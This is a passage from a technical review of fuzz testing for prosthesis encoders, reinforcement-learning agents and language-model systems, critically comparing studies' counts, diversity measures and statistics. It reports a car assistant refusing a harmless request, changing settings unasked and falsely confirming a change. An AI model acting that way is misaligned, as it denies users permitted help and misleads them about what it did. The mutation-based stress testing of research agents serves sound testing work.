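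A directed search needs this help more under some failure rules than others. A classifier has one margin per image, but the retinal encoder has 452 limits, and a fuzzer that always pursues the output closest to any limit will keep returning to whichever electrode overcharges most easily. The tester can give each limit its own share of the tests, or cluster the log at intervals and stop mutating seeds from clusters that already have enough examples. Clustering errors do less damage here than in a count of faults. Splitting one fault into two clusters only wastes some tests, but merging two faults may lead the fuzzer to abandon the rarer one, so the tester should keep a small share of the tests for clusters that seem to have enough examples.

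## What fuzzers find when counts and diversity are both measured

Two recent studies scored fuzzers on both the number and the variety of failures they found. Downing and colleagues tested encoders for visual prostheses, and *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that steer a car or keep a robot walking. In both studies, the method that found the most failures sometimes found the least varied ones. The reliability of the rankings depends on how the comparisons were set up.

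### Rules for a fair comparison

Every fuzzer in a comparison should get the same model, starting seeds, failure rule and budget. Whether that budget is running time or number of tests can change which fuzzer finds more failures. In 12 hours on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, MDPFuzz ran 359,301 tests and found 11,945 crashes, while QDFuzz, the quality-diversity fuzzer of Mazouni and colleagues, ran 131,919 tests and found 7,330. But 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 3.3% of MDPFuzz's. If those rates held throughout, QDFuzz would have found about 5,600 crashes in its first 100,000 tests and MDPFuzz about 3,300. Both studies chose equal running time, and Kang and colleagues ran every method for 12 hours on the same hardware.

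Fuzzers also need to be run several times, because each run depends on thousands of random choices. In five runs on CARLA, a driving simulator, MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes with a standard deviation of about 160. The 95% confidence interval for that average is roughly 90 to 490, which includes the averages of four of its five competitors.

The number of runs also limits what a statistical test can show. Kang and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares runs in pairs. If one fuzzer does better in all *n* pairs, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/2ⁿ, or 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. Five runs in one environment therefore cannot reach the usual 0.05 level, however large the difference. The study gives one statistical ranking across its three environments, presumably by pooling the runs, so its significance levels give little information about any single environment.

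Every comparison of fuzzers should include random testing, because it shows how much the guidance adds. He and colleagues left it out when they compared their fuzzer, CureFuzz, with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which proposes starting states with a diffusion model (a network that generates new examples by gradually removing noise). On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz averaged 658 crashes, G-Model 281 and MDPFuzz 126. Kang and colleagues instead found the most crashes with MDPFuzz, at 11,945, compared with 1,050 for G-Model and 1,000 for CureFuzz. Random testing found 8,026, more than either G-Model or CureFuzz.

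A change of version probably explains much of this reversal, since a new fuzzer that beats an outdated version of its rival may not beat the current one. Kang and colleagues tested the updated MDPFuzz because, they say, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) showed that simpler rules often found crashes better than the program's original coverage guidance. The two studies also used different seeds and hardware, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to the update.

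A fair comparison also requires tuning every method equally. Downing and colleagues took the settings for neuron coverage from earlier papers but tuned their own signals in short pilot runs. The journal version of their study adds that they judged the settings by the number and type of violations found. The unequal tuning gives their signals an advantage of unknown size.

Diversity scores should be compared on samples of equal size, such as the sets of 200 violations that Downing and colleagues draw. Kang and colleagues count clusters and don't report drawing equal samples first, although the number of crashes per method on BipedalWalker ranged from 97 to 11,945.

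### Search strategies for prosthesis encoders

Downing and colleagues worked with nine encoders, six for the retina and three for the visual cortex. They compared eleven coverage signals and four simple strategies that use no coverage signal. Five of the signals are kinds of neuron coverage, and the other six are their own black-box signals. Four of these six divide outputs or violations into bins, and the other two bin the input image's pixel values or features.

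Each strategy started from six sets of seeds, three from the encoder's training images and three from ImageNet to test the encoder on unfamiliar photographs. The published scores are averages over the seed sets and over three simulated users, because the same pulses produce different visual impressions in different people.

VO-KMOC, which bins the output values, and VO-KMVP, which bins each quantity as a proportion of its safety limit, did best on violations and diversity combined for both the retinal and the cortical encoders. Both signals guide the fuzzer towards new outputs, and they beat neuron coverage and the two signals based on the input image.

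The plots show standard errors only for the three best strategies, so readers can't tell how reliably the others rank below them. In the journal version, Downing and colleagues added conventional testing, which runs the encoder on its unmutated test images. It found fewer violations than fuzzing, as one would expect, because a fixed set of images runs out. The failing images it found for the cortical encoder were still varied.

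Local perturbation, the simple strategy that keeps mutating the seed with the most violations, found more violations than any other strategy but scored lowest for diversity. It scored 1.60 for violations and −0.78 for diversity on the retinal encoders, and 2.80 and −0.94 on the cortical ones. The journal version describes both scales as running from 0 to 1, so the worst of the other strategies must be at 0 and the best at 1. On the retinal encoders, local perturbation therefore beat the best of the others on violations by 60% of the gap between the best and the worst, and fell below the least diverse of them by 78% of the corresponding gap.

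Downing and colleagues left local perturbation out of their plots as an outlier and gave its scores in the text. This keeps the plots readable, but the abstract's claim that the two output signals led to the most unsafe outputs is true only if local perturbation is excluded.

### The trouble with one combined score

Downing and colleagues rank the strategies by averaging the two normalized scores. Local perturbation would get (1.60 − 0.78)/2 = 0.41 for the retinal encoders and (2.80 − 0.94)/2 = 0.93 for the cortical ones.

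The other strategies can't exceed 1 on either scale, so to beat an average of 0.93, one of them would need more than 0.86 on both. The least diverse search in the study could therefore rank at or near the top for the cortical encoders. If slightly more copies raised its violation score to 2.95, its average would exceed 1 and it would be certain to rank first.

The average has this defect because extra violations can make up for any lack of diversity, and a fuzzer can always produce more violations by copying existing ones.

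Normalizing the scores also makes the result depend on which strategies are compared. Suppose strategy P scores 0.30 for violations and 0.80 for diversity, and strategy Q scores 0.80 and 0.35. Q wins, with an average of 0.575 to P's 0.55. If the tester then widens both scales to include local perturbation's cortical results, violations run from 0 to 2.80 and diversity from −0.94 to 1. On the rescaled scores, P wins with an average of about 0.50 to Q's 0.48.

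| Strategy | Violations, rescaled | Diversity, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30/2.80 = 0.11 | (0.80 + 0.94)/1.94 = 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.80/2.80 = 0.29 | (0.35 + 0.94)/1.94 = 0.66 | 0.48 |

P now ranks first, although neither strategy has found anything new. The violation scale was stretched more than the diversity scale, so violations now carry less weight.

It is safer to report the count and the diversity separately, in their original units, and to call one fuzzer better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. A tester who needs a single ranking can set a minimum diversity in advance and compare counts only among the fuzzers that reach it, which would exclude local perturbation.

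### Ranking encoders trained for safety

Downing and colleagues also used VO-KMVP to compare the nine encoders, several of which were trained with extra safety terms. For instance, a penalty on long pulses worsens an encoder's training score when it produces them. Validation loss measures how badly an encoder does its ordinary job on images held back from training, so lower is better.

| Encoder | What is different | Validation loss | What fuzzing found |
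|---|---|---|---|
| R-DSE | original retinal encoder | 0.0500 | more than 500,000 timing and charge violations |
| R-DSE-L | more training data, revised model of the eye's response | 0.0625 | reference for the next four |
| R-DSE-L, duration penalty | discourages long pulses | 0.0703 | fewer charge violations, more total-current violations |
| R-DSE-L, frequency penalty | discourages high frequencies | 0.0537 | fewer violations |
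| R-DSE-L, both penalties | discourages both | 0.0592 | few timing violations, more charge violations |
| R-DSE-L, clipped frequency | enforces a maximum frequency | 0.0628 | largest drop in timing violations |
| C-Viseon | original cortical encoder | 0.074 | reference for the next two |
| C-Viseon, neighbour penalty | discourages activating adjacent electrodes | 0.083 | fewer violations of the active-electrode limit |
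| C-Viseon, coactivation model | assumes that nearby active electrodes amplify one another | 0.088 | fewer violations of the active-electrode limit |

Validation loss predicted safety poorly. The original retinal encoder had the lowest loss of the six but so many violations that Downing and colleagues left it off their chart. Its loss may not be strictly comparable, because its training data differed. In a cleaner comparison, the frequency penalty lowered both the loss and the number of violations relative to R-DSE-L, so improving safety did not reduce accuracy in this case.

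Clipping works because a maximum frequency guarantees a minimum cycle length, so every sufficiently short pulse fits. If the maximum were 50 hertz, for example, each cycle would last at least 20 milliseconds, and no phase of 10 milliseconds or less could break the timing limit.

Other changes reduced one kind of violation but increased another. With only the duration penalty, charge violations fell but total-current violations rose, possibly because the encoder made up for shorter pulses with larger amplitudes, which raise the total current even if the charge per pulse falls. Every cortical variant also produced violations, and Downing and colleagues report that modelling the interaction between electrodes tended to increase unsafe amplitudes.

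The breakdown by limit makes these results useful, because a total would have hidden the trade-offs. But Downing and colleagues ranked the encoders by counts alone and gave no diversity scores for the variants, despite their own warning about counts. If a penalty halves the number of charge violations, it may have removed half of the faults, or it may have made one common fault harder to trigger. Counting the overcharged electrodes in equal samples from each encoder would help to show which happened.

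### Crashes and clusters in reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues used three environments of increasing difficulty. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the fuzzers changed only its starting position. In BipedalWalker, they changed 15 numbers that describe the starting conditions, including the terrain. In CARLA, they changed 63 numbers that describe conditions such as the weather and the positions of other vehicles. On 1,000 random starting states, the agents failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time, respectively.

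Crashes in CARLA included collisions and failures to reach the destination within 200 steps. To exclude impossible tasks, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent completed the same task. The second agent for CARLA failed on 2.5% of random starting states, so the check probably discarded some real crashes that both agents shared.

The study included random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles earlier runs. A crash was "unique" if its starting state or its trajectory differed from those of all the others. Kang and colleagues also compressed the data with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few, and then grouped the crashes with *k*-means, once by starting state and once by trajectory. These clusters are more informative than the counts, which include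 almost every near-duplicate. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | BipedalWalker: crashes | Input clusters | Behaviour clusters | CARLA: crashes | Input clusters | Behaviour clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
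| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of behaviour. Its 291 crashes fell into 2.0 clusters, while G-Model's 188 crashes fell into 10.4. SeqDivFuzz found only 77 crashes, but they covered four times as many clusters as MDPFuzz's.

On BipedalWalker, random testing found two-thirds as many crashes as MDPFuzz, but they fell into slightly more clusters. Random testing completed 444,764 tests in 12 hours, more than any other method, because it spends no time on guidance. SeqDivFuzz completed only 7,413 in the same time because its diversity calculations are slow. Its tests were also less likely to find a crash (1.3%, compared with 1.8% for random testing).

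Guidance mattered more in CARLA, where random testing ranked fourth of six methods by failure count. Each simulation takes so long that guidance adds relatively little time, and all six methods completed between about 1,900 and 2,400 tests. Guidance made little difference in MountainCar, where there was only one number to vary. Random testing found 5,731 crashes and MDPFuzz found 5,861, and every method's crashes formed exactly 2.0 behaviour clusters.

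CureFuzz's result on BipedalWalker looks like an artefact. It found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of the five runs, the same as the number of starting seeds. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz discards seeds aggressively and ran out of them within eight hours. It probably found one crash per seed and would have found more with more seeds.

The study's text gives SeqDivFuzz the highest output diversity on BipedalWalker, at 8.0, but the table lists 8.0 for inputs and only 2.0 for behaviours. In the statistical comparison of behaviour clusters, QDFuzz, random testing and G-Model are in the top group, while SeqDivFuzz is in the second with MDPFuzz and CureFuzz. The abstract's conclusion that SeqDivFuzz excels at finding diverse crash behaviours therefore has little support. Its crashes did start from more varied conditions in two environments, but the differences in input clusters between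 the six methods were not statistically significant overall.

### What a score of 2.0 means

Of the 36 cluster scores for the three environments, 20 are exactly 2.0 with no variation between runs, and none is lower. This suggests that the procedure can't return a score below 2.0.

The likely reason is the silhouette score, which Kang and colleagues use to choose the number of clusters. The score uses each point's distance to the nearest other cluster, so it needs at least two clusters. Scikit-learn documents this limit for *silhouette_score*, a standard implementation. If the program clusters each fuzzer's crashes separately and starts from two clusters, it will split even a thousand near-copies of one crash into two clusters.

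*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* pools the crashes of all methods before clustering them. Pooling would remove this minimum, because all of one method's crashes could then fall in a single shared cluster. Kang and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the crashes. They took their procedure from *The Pursuit of Diversity*, which does report scores of 1 for a walking robot that rarely failed.

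A fuzzer can also score 2.0 when it finds many kinds of crash. As in Biagiola and Tonella's study, the procedure accepts more clusters only if they raise the silhouette score by at least 20%. The silhouette score can't exceed 1, so if two clusters already score above 0.83, no larger number of clusters can be accepted. Suppose half of a fuzzer's crashes happen at the first junction and half at the last, with five distinct kinds at each. The two groups may lie so far apart that the procedure stops at two clusters and never separates the ten kinds. MDPFuzz's 2.0 in CARLA could therefore mean one kind of crash, two kinds, or two broad families that each contain several kinds.

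The unequal numbers of crashes make the BipedalWalker results harder to interpret. The three methods with more than 7,000 crashes have between 13.0 and 16.4 behaviour clusters, and the three with at most 1,050 all have 2.0. The second group may have found fewer kinds of fall, or their samples may have been too small for the clustering procedure to separate the kinds. Clustering 97 crashes from every method would show which. In CARLA, MDPFuzz had the most crashes but the fewest clusters. Its larger sample should have helped it, so its low score is more convincing.

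There is some evidence that the clusters correspond to causes. Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker crashes with a method that estimates how much each input affects the agent's decisions. In the two crashes from one cluster, the robot was unstable at low speed and fell forward, while in the two from another it failed to recover its footing and fell backward. Four examples are too few to establish how well the method works in general, but an engineer could use this difference.

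### Which crashes help to repair an agent

If diverse failures reveal more about an agent's weaknesses, retraining on them should improve it more. Kang and colleagues tested this on BipedalWalker. For each fuzzer, they split the crashes it found into single steps and mixed 10,000 of these with 90,000 steps from ordinary training. During retraining, each crash step was ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary step, so crash steps made up about 53% of the steps the agent retrained on. Every fuzzer contributed the same number of crash steps, so none could gain an advantage simply by finding more crashes.

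They then fuzzed each retrained agent for another 12 hours with all six methods. In the table, a negative number means a method found fewer crashes than before retraining. The last column gives the failure rate on the 1,000 random starting states, which was 1.6% before retraining.

| Source of the crashes | Change found by the same method | By random testing | By MDPFuzz | By QDFuzz | Failure rate afterwards |
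|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% | 1.6% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% | 1.3% |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | −24.5% | −51.2% | 2.6% |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% | 1.9% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | +15.3% | +2.9% | 1.3% |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% | 1.7% |

QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes after the agent had trained on QDFuzz's own crashes, and Kang and colleagues conclude from this that those crashes gave the largest improvement. But QDFuzz's count fell even further after training on crashes from SeqDivFuzz, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz or random testing, so it seems to fall easily whatever the agent trains on. Random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes in the agent trained on QDFuzz's crashes. Because an agent can learn to survive one fuzzer's tests while getting worse on others, the fuzzer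 that supplied the training data shouldn't be the only one used to test the result.

Only SeqDivFuzz's crashes lowered the count for every method with a nonzero count, including SeqDivFuzz itself. The table shows reductions from 2.0% for CureFuzz to 79.5% for QDFuzz, though the text gives the lower end as 17.5%. Crashes from MDPFuzz and from random testing lowered the count for five of the six methods. In these two cases, SeqDivFuzz's count rose from 85 to 105 and 98 respectively, increases small enough to be chance.

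The evidence that diversity made crashes more useful for retraining is suggestive at best. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied starting conditions on BipedalWalker but only 2.0 behaviour clusters, and QDFuzz had the reverse. If diversity explains why SeqDivFuzz's crashes were more useful, it is input diversity. Yet random testing scored only 2.0 on input diversity, and its crashes also helped against most methods. The study covers one agent and reports no variation between retraining runs. A more direct experiment would take all the crashes from one log, build two training sets of equal size, one from a single cluster and one from many, and retrain several agents on each.

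None of the retrained agents clearly improved on random starting states. The original agent failed on 16 of the 1,000 states, and after retraining on QDFuzz's crashes it failed on 19. If the reported regression rate is a share of all 1,000 states, retraining on QDFuzz's crashes fixed about 12 failures and introduced about 15, while retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes fixed about 14 and introduced about 14. The lowest failure count was 13, after retraining on crashes from MDPFuzz or G-Model, and chance could explain a drop of that size.

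CureFuzz's results on repaired agents also differ between studies. He and colleagues found 73% fewer faults after repair, while Kang and colleagues later found 804 crashes both before and after. A limited supply of seeds may partly explain the difference. In the later study, CureFuzz's count stayed between 785 and 804 whichever crashes the agent was retrained on, much as one would expect if the seeds limit the count.

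Crashes can also be used to train a monitor that warns of a coming failure. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on the last 25 steps before each crash and a random 25-step sequence from each successful run. It was at least 93% accurate even on crashes from fuzzers it hadn't trained on, compared with 70% for always predicting success. The task is fairly easy, however, because a robot may already be falling in its last 25 steps. The result shows that falls look alike near the end, whatever their cause. Testing the monitor on steps from well before the crash would show whether it can give a useful warning.

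### Where the studies agree and differ

In both studies, a method could find many failures with very little diversity. Local perturbation did this by design, and MDPFuzz did it in CARLA because its search kept returning to similar crashes. *The Pursuit of Diversity* reports a similar result for an agent that parks a car. Over 50 runs, a search that looked only for likely failures found a median of 14.5 failures in 5 clusters. A version that also looked for varied inputs found only 10 failures, but in 7 clusters.

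For that study's driving agent, the search for varied inputs did not make the failing roads more varied. Their normalized entropy was 57%, compared with 62% for the simpler search. But the entropy of the car's trajectories rose from 34% to 72%. As on BipedalWalker, input diversity was a poor guide to behavioural diversity.

The two main studies differ most on the value of guidance. Downing and colleagues found that the best output signals beat every unguided strategy on the combined score, apart from local perturbation, which was excluded. Kang and colleagues found that random testing produced more crashes than most guided methods in two of three environments, and that its behaviour clusters were statistically on a par with the best.

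Part of the difference comes from what "random" means in each study. In the reinforcement-learning study, a random test is a new, mostly legitimate starting state, similar to those in the agent's training. The random images fed to the prostheses are visual noise, and the other unguided strategies stay close to their seeds or drift at random. The prosthesis signals are also computed from the same outputs that the safety limits apply to, whereas several of the reinforcement-learning fuzzers search for unfamiliar states, which need not be dangerous. Guidance seems most worthwhile when its signal relates directly to the failure rule and takes little computation compared with running the model.

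Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast fuzzer such as MDPFuzz with one designed to find diverse failures, because the methods' crashes came from almost entirely different starting seeds. This evidence is weaker than it appears, since two fuzzers can start from different seeds and still make the robot fall in the same way. Before adopting a second fuzzer, a tester can run both briefly, pool equal samples of their crashes, cluster the pool once and count the clusters that contain only the second fuzzer's crashes.

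## Fuzzing systems built on language models

A fuzzer can sort the 675 numbers from a prosthesis encoder into bins, but a system built on a language model returns text, and there is no fixed list of possible answers to divide into bins. "Two", "a pair" and a long paragraph that ends in "two" may all be the same answer, so the fuzzer needs a judge model even to decide whether a test failed. Mutation is also riskier, because changing one word of a question can change its correct answer.

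These systems are also random and slow. In one 24-hour run, the fuzzer in *EMBERS* completed 1,233 tests, or one every 70 seconds, so rerunning every failure takes a long time.

### How research systems go wrong

*EMBERS* targets deep research systems, which split a difficult question into subquestions, search the web for each one and combine what they find into an answer. Before building the fuzzer, the team collected 1,932 recorded runs from three such systems (DeepDiver, WebSailor and WebExplorer). They drew 384 failed runs at random and looked in each for the earliest error that the system never corrected. They sorted these errors into nine types and wrote mutations to provoke eight of them.

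| Stage | What went wrong | Share of failures | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subquestions | misread an ambiguous phrase | 18.8% | make dates or references easier to misread |
| Subquestions | didn't recognize something described indirectly | 10.9% | replace a name with a description |
| Subquestions | dropped a necessary condition | 18.5% | make conditions less explicit |
| Subquestions | overlooked a clue | 17.4% | add true but irrelevant background |
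| Search | followed a popular related topic | 4.7% | add such a topic to the search |
| Search | worded the search badly | 5.7% | add unrelated words, or make the search colloquial (two rules) |
| Search | mistranslated a name | 2.6% | mix languages or use unusual translations |
| Search | couldn't read a relevant page | 11.2% | none, because the cause lies outside the system |
| Final reasoning | found the facts but got a simple sum, count or ordering wrong | 10.2% | add a small calculation |

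Nearly two-thirds of the failures began before the first search. One system had to find the number of female athletes at an Olympics connected with the main cauldron of the 1984 Los Angeles Games. The question referred to the 1932 Olympics, but the system assumed a later one, so all its searches were about the wrong event.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Two people examined the first 100 runs together and then split the rest, so most labels reflect one person's judgment. Nobody tested whether correcting the supposed first error would fix the system's answer.

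### From a correct answer to a wrong one

Most of the hard questions drop out because the system has to answer each seed question correctly in three screening runs. WebSailor's 32-billion-parameter model passed the screening on 400 of 824 questions from FRAMES, a set that requires combining several sources, but on only 90 of 1,266 from BrowseComp, a harder set of web searches. The results therefore show how easily the system can be made to fail on questions it normally gets right.

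For each test, the fuzzer chooses with equal probability whether to change the user's question or one of the system's own searches, then picks a rule that fits. A language model works out which parts of the text may change, checks the proposed change against the web and writes the new version. For example, it might turn "Peacemaker TV series filming location" into "Where did they shoot the Peacemaker show?" The system starts again if the question has changed, but if a search has changed, it keeps its earlier steps and continues from that search.

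The failure rule is pass-to-fail: the judge model accepted the original answer but rejects the new one.

A mutated question that the system still answers correctly can become a new seed. To limit the number of mutations that pile up, the fuzzer gives each seed the weight

e^(−0.3 × (*g* + 0.5*u*)),

where *g* is the number of mutations separating it from the original question and *u* is how often the fuzzer has used it. An unused original has a weight of 1. A seed that is two mutations away and has been used four times has a weight of about 0.30.

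### The parts that are not black-box

*EMBERS* reads and alters the system's intermediate steps, but never reads the model's weights or activations. The four search mutations need access to the subquestions and searches, and the ability to restart a run in the middle. The team had recorded runs from DeepDiver, a proprietary system, but couldn't fuzz it because they lacked this access.

A tester who can see only questions and answers can still use the other five mutations, the three screening runs and the failure rule, which provide most of the method's value. Error types corresponding to the five question mutations account for 76% of the 384 failures, and those corresponding to the search mutations account for 13%. The two mutations with the highest failure rates also change the question. Of the tests that made a condition less explicit, 66% failed, as did 55% of those that replaced a name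 with a description. Adding unrelated words to a search caused failure in only 21% of tests.

### What the failure count means

The team ran the fuzzer for 24 hours in each of 16 settings, one for each combination of two research frameworks, two models and four sets of questions. The fuzzer recorded 8,340 failures, 3.21 times as many as the strongest baseline, DR-Arena, which writes new research tasks from live web pages. It also ran 3.11 times as many tests as DR-Arena, so each of its tests was only about 3% more likely to produce a failure.

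DR-Arena is a poor baseline for this failure rule. Human checkers found that only 28% of its inputs were still requests for the same information as the original question. When the question has changed, an answer that differs from the old reference may well be correct. RobustAlpacaEval is a fairer comparison because it only paraphrases, and its inputs kept the original meaning 99% of the time. *EMBERS* found 7.87 times as many failures as RobustAlpacaEval in 4.45 times as many tests, or nearly 1.8 times as many per test. Surprisingly, *EMBERS* ran more tests even though it checks facts online. It probably saved much of the time by continuing runs from the middle, and a black-box tester would lose that advantage.

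Human checkers found that 93.5% of the *EMBERS* inputs they examined kept the original request, and slightly fewer kept all the information needed to answer it. They agreed with 88.0% of the judge model's verdicts, and the errors were split about equally between recorded passes and failures. GPT-6 gave similar figures on the same sample, but it found the necessary information in 33% of DR-Arena's inputs, while people found it in 66%. A model's approval of valid inputs is therefore weak evidence that it can recognize doubtful ones.

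In 63% of the invalid inputs, the mutation had removed a detail needed to identify the answer. One mutation replaced the year and the scores in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest with vague descriptions, leaving no way to tell which countries it meant. The two most productive mutations can be expected to cause this kind of damage, so their high failure rates probably include many unanswerable questions. Measuring validity separately for each mutation would show how many. Another 32% of the invalid inputs asked for something extra, such as the sum of the digits in a former vice president's age at death.

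### Retraining on the results

The team also used the recorded runs to retrain WebSailor's model. They first trained it to imitate runs that ended in a correct answer, then used correct runs as positive examples and incorrect runs as negative ones. The training questions were different from the evaluation questions. After retraining, the share of questions that the model answered correctly in all three runs rose from 48.5% to 54.5% on FRAMES, and from 60.4% to 69.6% on a Chinese version of FRAMES with 230 questions.

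These gains are useful, but the experiment doesn't show that the mutations caused them, because it had no control that trained on the same number of unmutated runs, which might have done as well. The Chinese questions are translations from the same collection, so the second result is not independent of the first. The evaluation also used only unmutated questions, so it didn't test whether the model became more robust to mutations.

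### A label for the test, not for the failure

To keep the search varied, *EMBERS* labels each input with the original question and the last mutation rule applied to it. It keeps a passing input as a seed only if the system took more steps to answer it than any earlier input with the same label. It favors longer runs because failed runs in the first study averaged 19.9 steps and successful ones 15.2, though harder questions could also explain that difference.

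The pair requires no extra computation or comparison of texts. But it depends only on how the fuzzer made the test, not on the system's wrong answer. If a system can't identify people from indirect descriptions, replacing names with such descriptions in 80 questions would produce 80 different pairs for one fault. If the fuzzer first obscures a name and then adds an unrelated word to a search, the pair includes only the second change, even if the first caused the error.

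Random errors can also produce failures under most labels. In the run with 1,233 tests, 89 of the 90 original questions led to at least one failure, which the team takes as support for using the original question as a sign of diversity. But each question had about 14 tests, so if every test had a 20% chance of failing regardless of the mutation, about 86 of the 90 questions would still have produced a failure. The team acknowledges that more failures need not mean more distinct defects, and that different labels may not correspond to different defects.

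The evidence that the label helps the search is also weak. Turning off the rules for keeping and weighting seeds, which rely partly on the label, reduced the number of failures by 4.6%. The label is meant to make failures more varied, but that experiment didn't measure variety. The difference could also be noise. In another variant, the fuzzer chose at random among all nine mutation rules, which should have raised the share of question mutations only from 50% to 56%. Yet on one set of questions, the number of failures fell from 372 to 194. Either the variant also applied rules to texts they didn't suit, or the counts vary a lot from run to run.

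One could test the label directly by reading 100 of the failed runs, classifying them by the nine error types and counting how often the error matched the mutation. The team had already done this kind of reading for the first study.

### Word overlap and embeddings

Most diversity measures that use the texts themselves are either overlap measures, which count the words or short phrases that texts share, or embedding measures, which compare the texts' embeddings.

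*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared 12 diversity measures on sets of four sentences written from the same few words. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set, and the paper reports how often each measure matched GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse. A common overlap measure based on three-word phrases matched 48% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A Vendi score computed from embeddings matched 73% to 81% of the time.

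Most of the gap came from deliberately bad sentences. Shuffling the words of a sentence destroys its phrases, so the overlap measure scored shuffled sentences as highly diverse. On well-formed sentences, the two measures agreed with GPT-4o 67% to 74% and 72% to 80% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o was also instructed not to count nonsense as diversity, so part of the result was built into the test. Still, a fuzzer garbles some inputs, so it needs a diversity measure that doesn't reward garbling.

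Overlap is even riskier as a search target. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a model trained to avoid repeating four-word phrases across its answers often raised its score by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

Neither group of measures is best for every task. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) selected test inputs far from those already run. Compression distance, which did badly on image features, found failures faster in tasks such as matching brackets and counting objects, while sentence embeddings did better in others.

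### A search that spreads out its failures

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to guide a search and to score it. They tested assistants that find places to visit or operate a car's lights, windows and heating. They couldn't sort the answers into categories, so they sorted the requests instead, by features such as type of venue, minimum rating, slang and missing words. A language model turned each combination of features into a sentence. The plain search looked for the worst responses. The diversified search also rewarded requests unlike those that had already failed, and regularly replaced passing tests with new ones far from the known failures.

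They compared the methods by the share of pooled clusters each reached, as Biagiola and Tonella did with trajectories, but they embedded each request together with its response and drew samples of equal size from each method. The table gives averages over three language models, with two hours per run.

| System | Failures: plain | Diversified | Random | Clusters reached: plain | Diversified | Random |
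|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

The plain search found the most failures, but in samples of equal size its failures were never the most varied. Those from random testing were at least as varied in all three systems. This comparison measures the variety in a typical handful of failures, but the plain search's full log of 90 car-control failures may well contain more kinds than the 25 failures random testing found. A tester deciding how to spend two hours also needs the number of clusters in the full logs.

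The scores may also be slightly biased towards the diversified search, because that search spreads out the embeddings of the requests and the clusters depend partly on those requests. There was a similar overlap between geometric diversity and the fault clusters of Aghababaeyan and colleagues.

### Topic or cause

An embedding of a question mostly captures its subject. Suppose a system says that an actor has two children instead of three, says that a novelist wrote four books instead of five, and names the wrong city as the actor's birthplace. Grouping by subject puts the first and third failures together, but the first and second probably share a cause, since the system stopped counting too early in both.

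*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to group failures by cause. A language model compares each wrong answer with the reference answer and describes the error. The tool embeds each question together with its error description and clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN. A language model then names what the failures in each cluster have in common, using typical failures from the centre and others from the edge. To help show where the weakness stops, the tool pairs the edge failures with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly.

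People who checked the clusters gave them an average accuracy of 0.93, but 32% to 51% of the failures, depending on the model under test, belonged to no cluster. The clusters also changed with the HDBSCAN settings, which the tester chooses. Huang and colleagues tried a range of settings and took every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one of them. On average, such a pair shared a cluster in 55% to 82% of the settings, again depending on the model. The researchers call this stable, but at the lower end the average pair was separated in almost half the settings.

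They also found that models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86) and concluded that the number of clusters reflects the diversity of failures. But every model had the same number of tests, so weaker models had more failures to cluster, which could also explain the correlation. Clustering an equal number of failures from each model would separate the two explanations.

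In the car-control study, a person made the final grouping. A language model summarized the failures of BMW's assistant, and Sorokin and colleagues clustered the summaries together with the requests and responses. An expert with seven years' experience of testing such assistants read 20 tests from each cluster and recommended merging some of them, which left six types:

- ignoring part of a request
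- leaving something off when the request was to turn it on
- asking an unnecessary question
- changing something the user hadn't mentioned
- confirming a change that never happened
- refusing a harmless request, such as one to "kill the fan"

The printed examples of an unrequested change and a false confirmation contain the same reply. In the first, the assistant closed the windows and switched off the headlights unasked. In the second, the user had asked for both, and the assistant said the headlights were off when they weren't. The two may be one test quoted at different lengths, but a reply's wording can't show whether it is true. The tester therefore has to compare the car's state before and after, and include the difference in the data the program clusters.

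### Do the measures agree with people?

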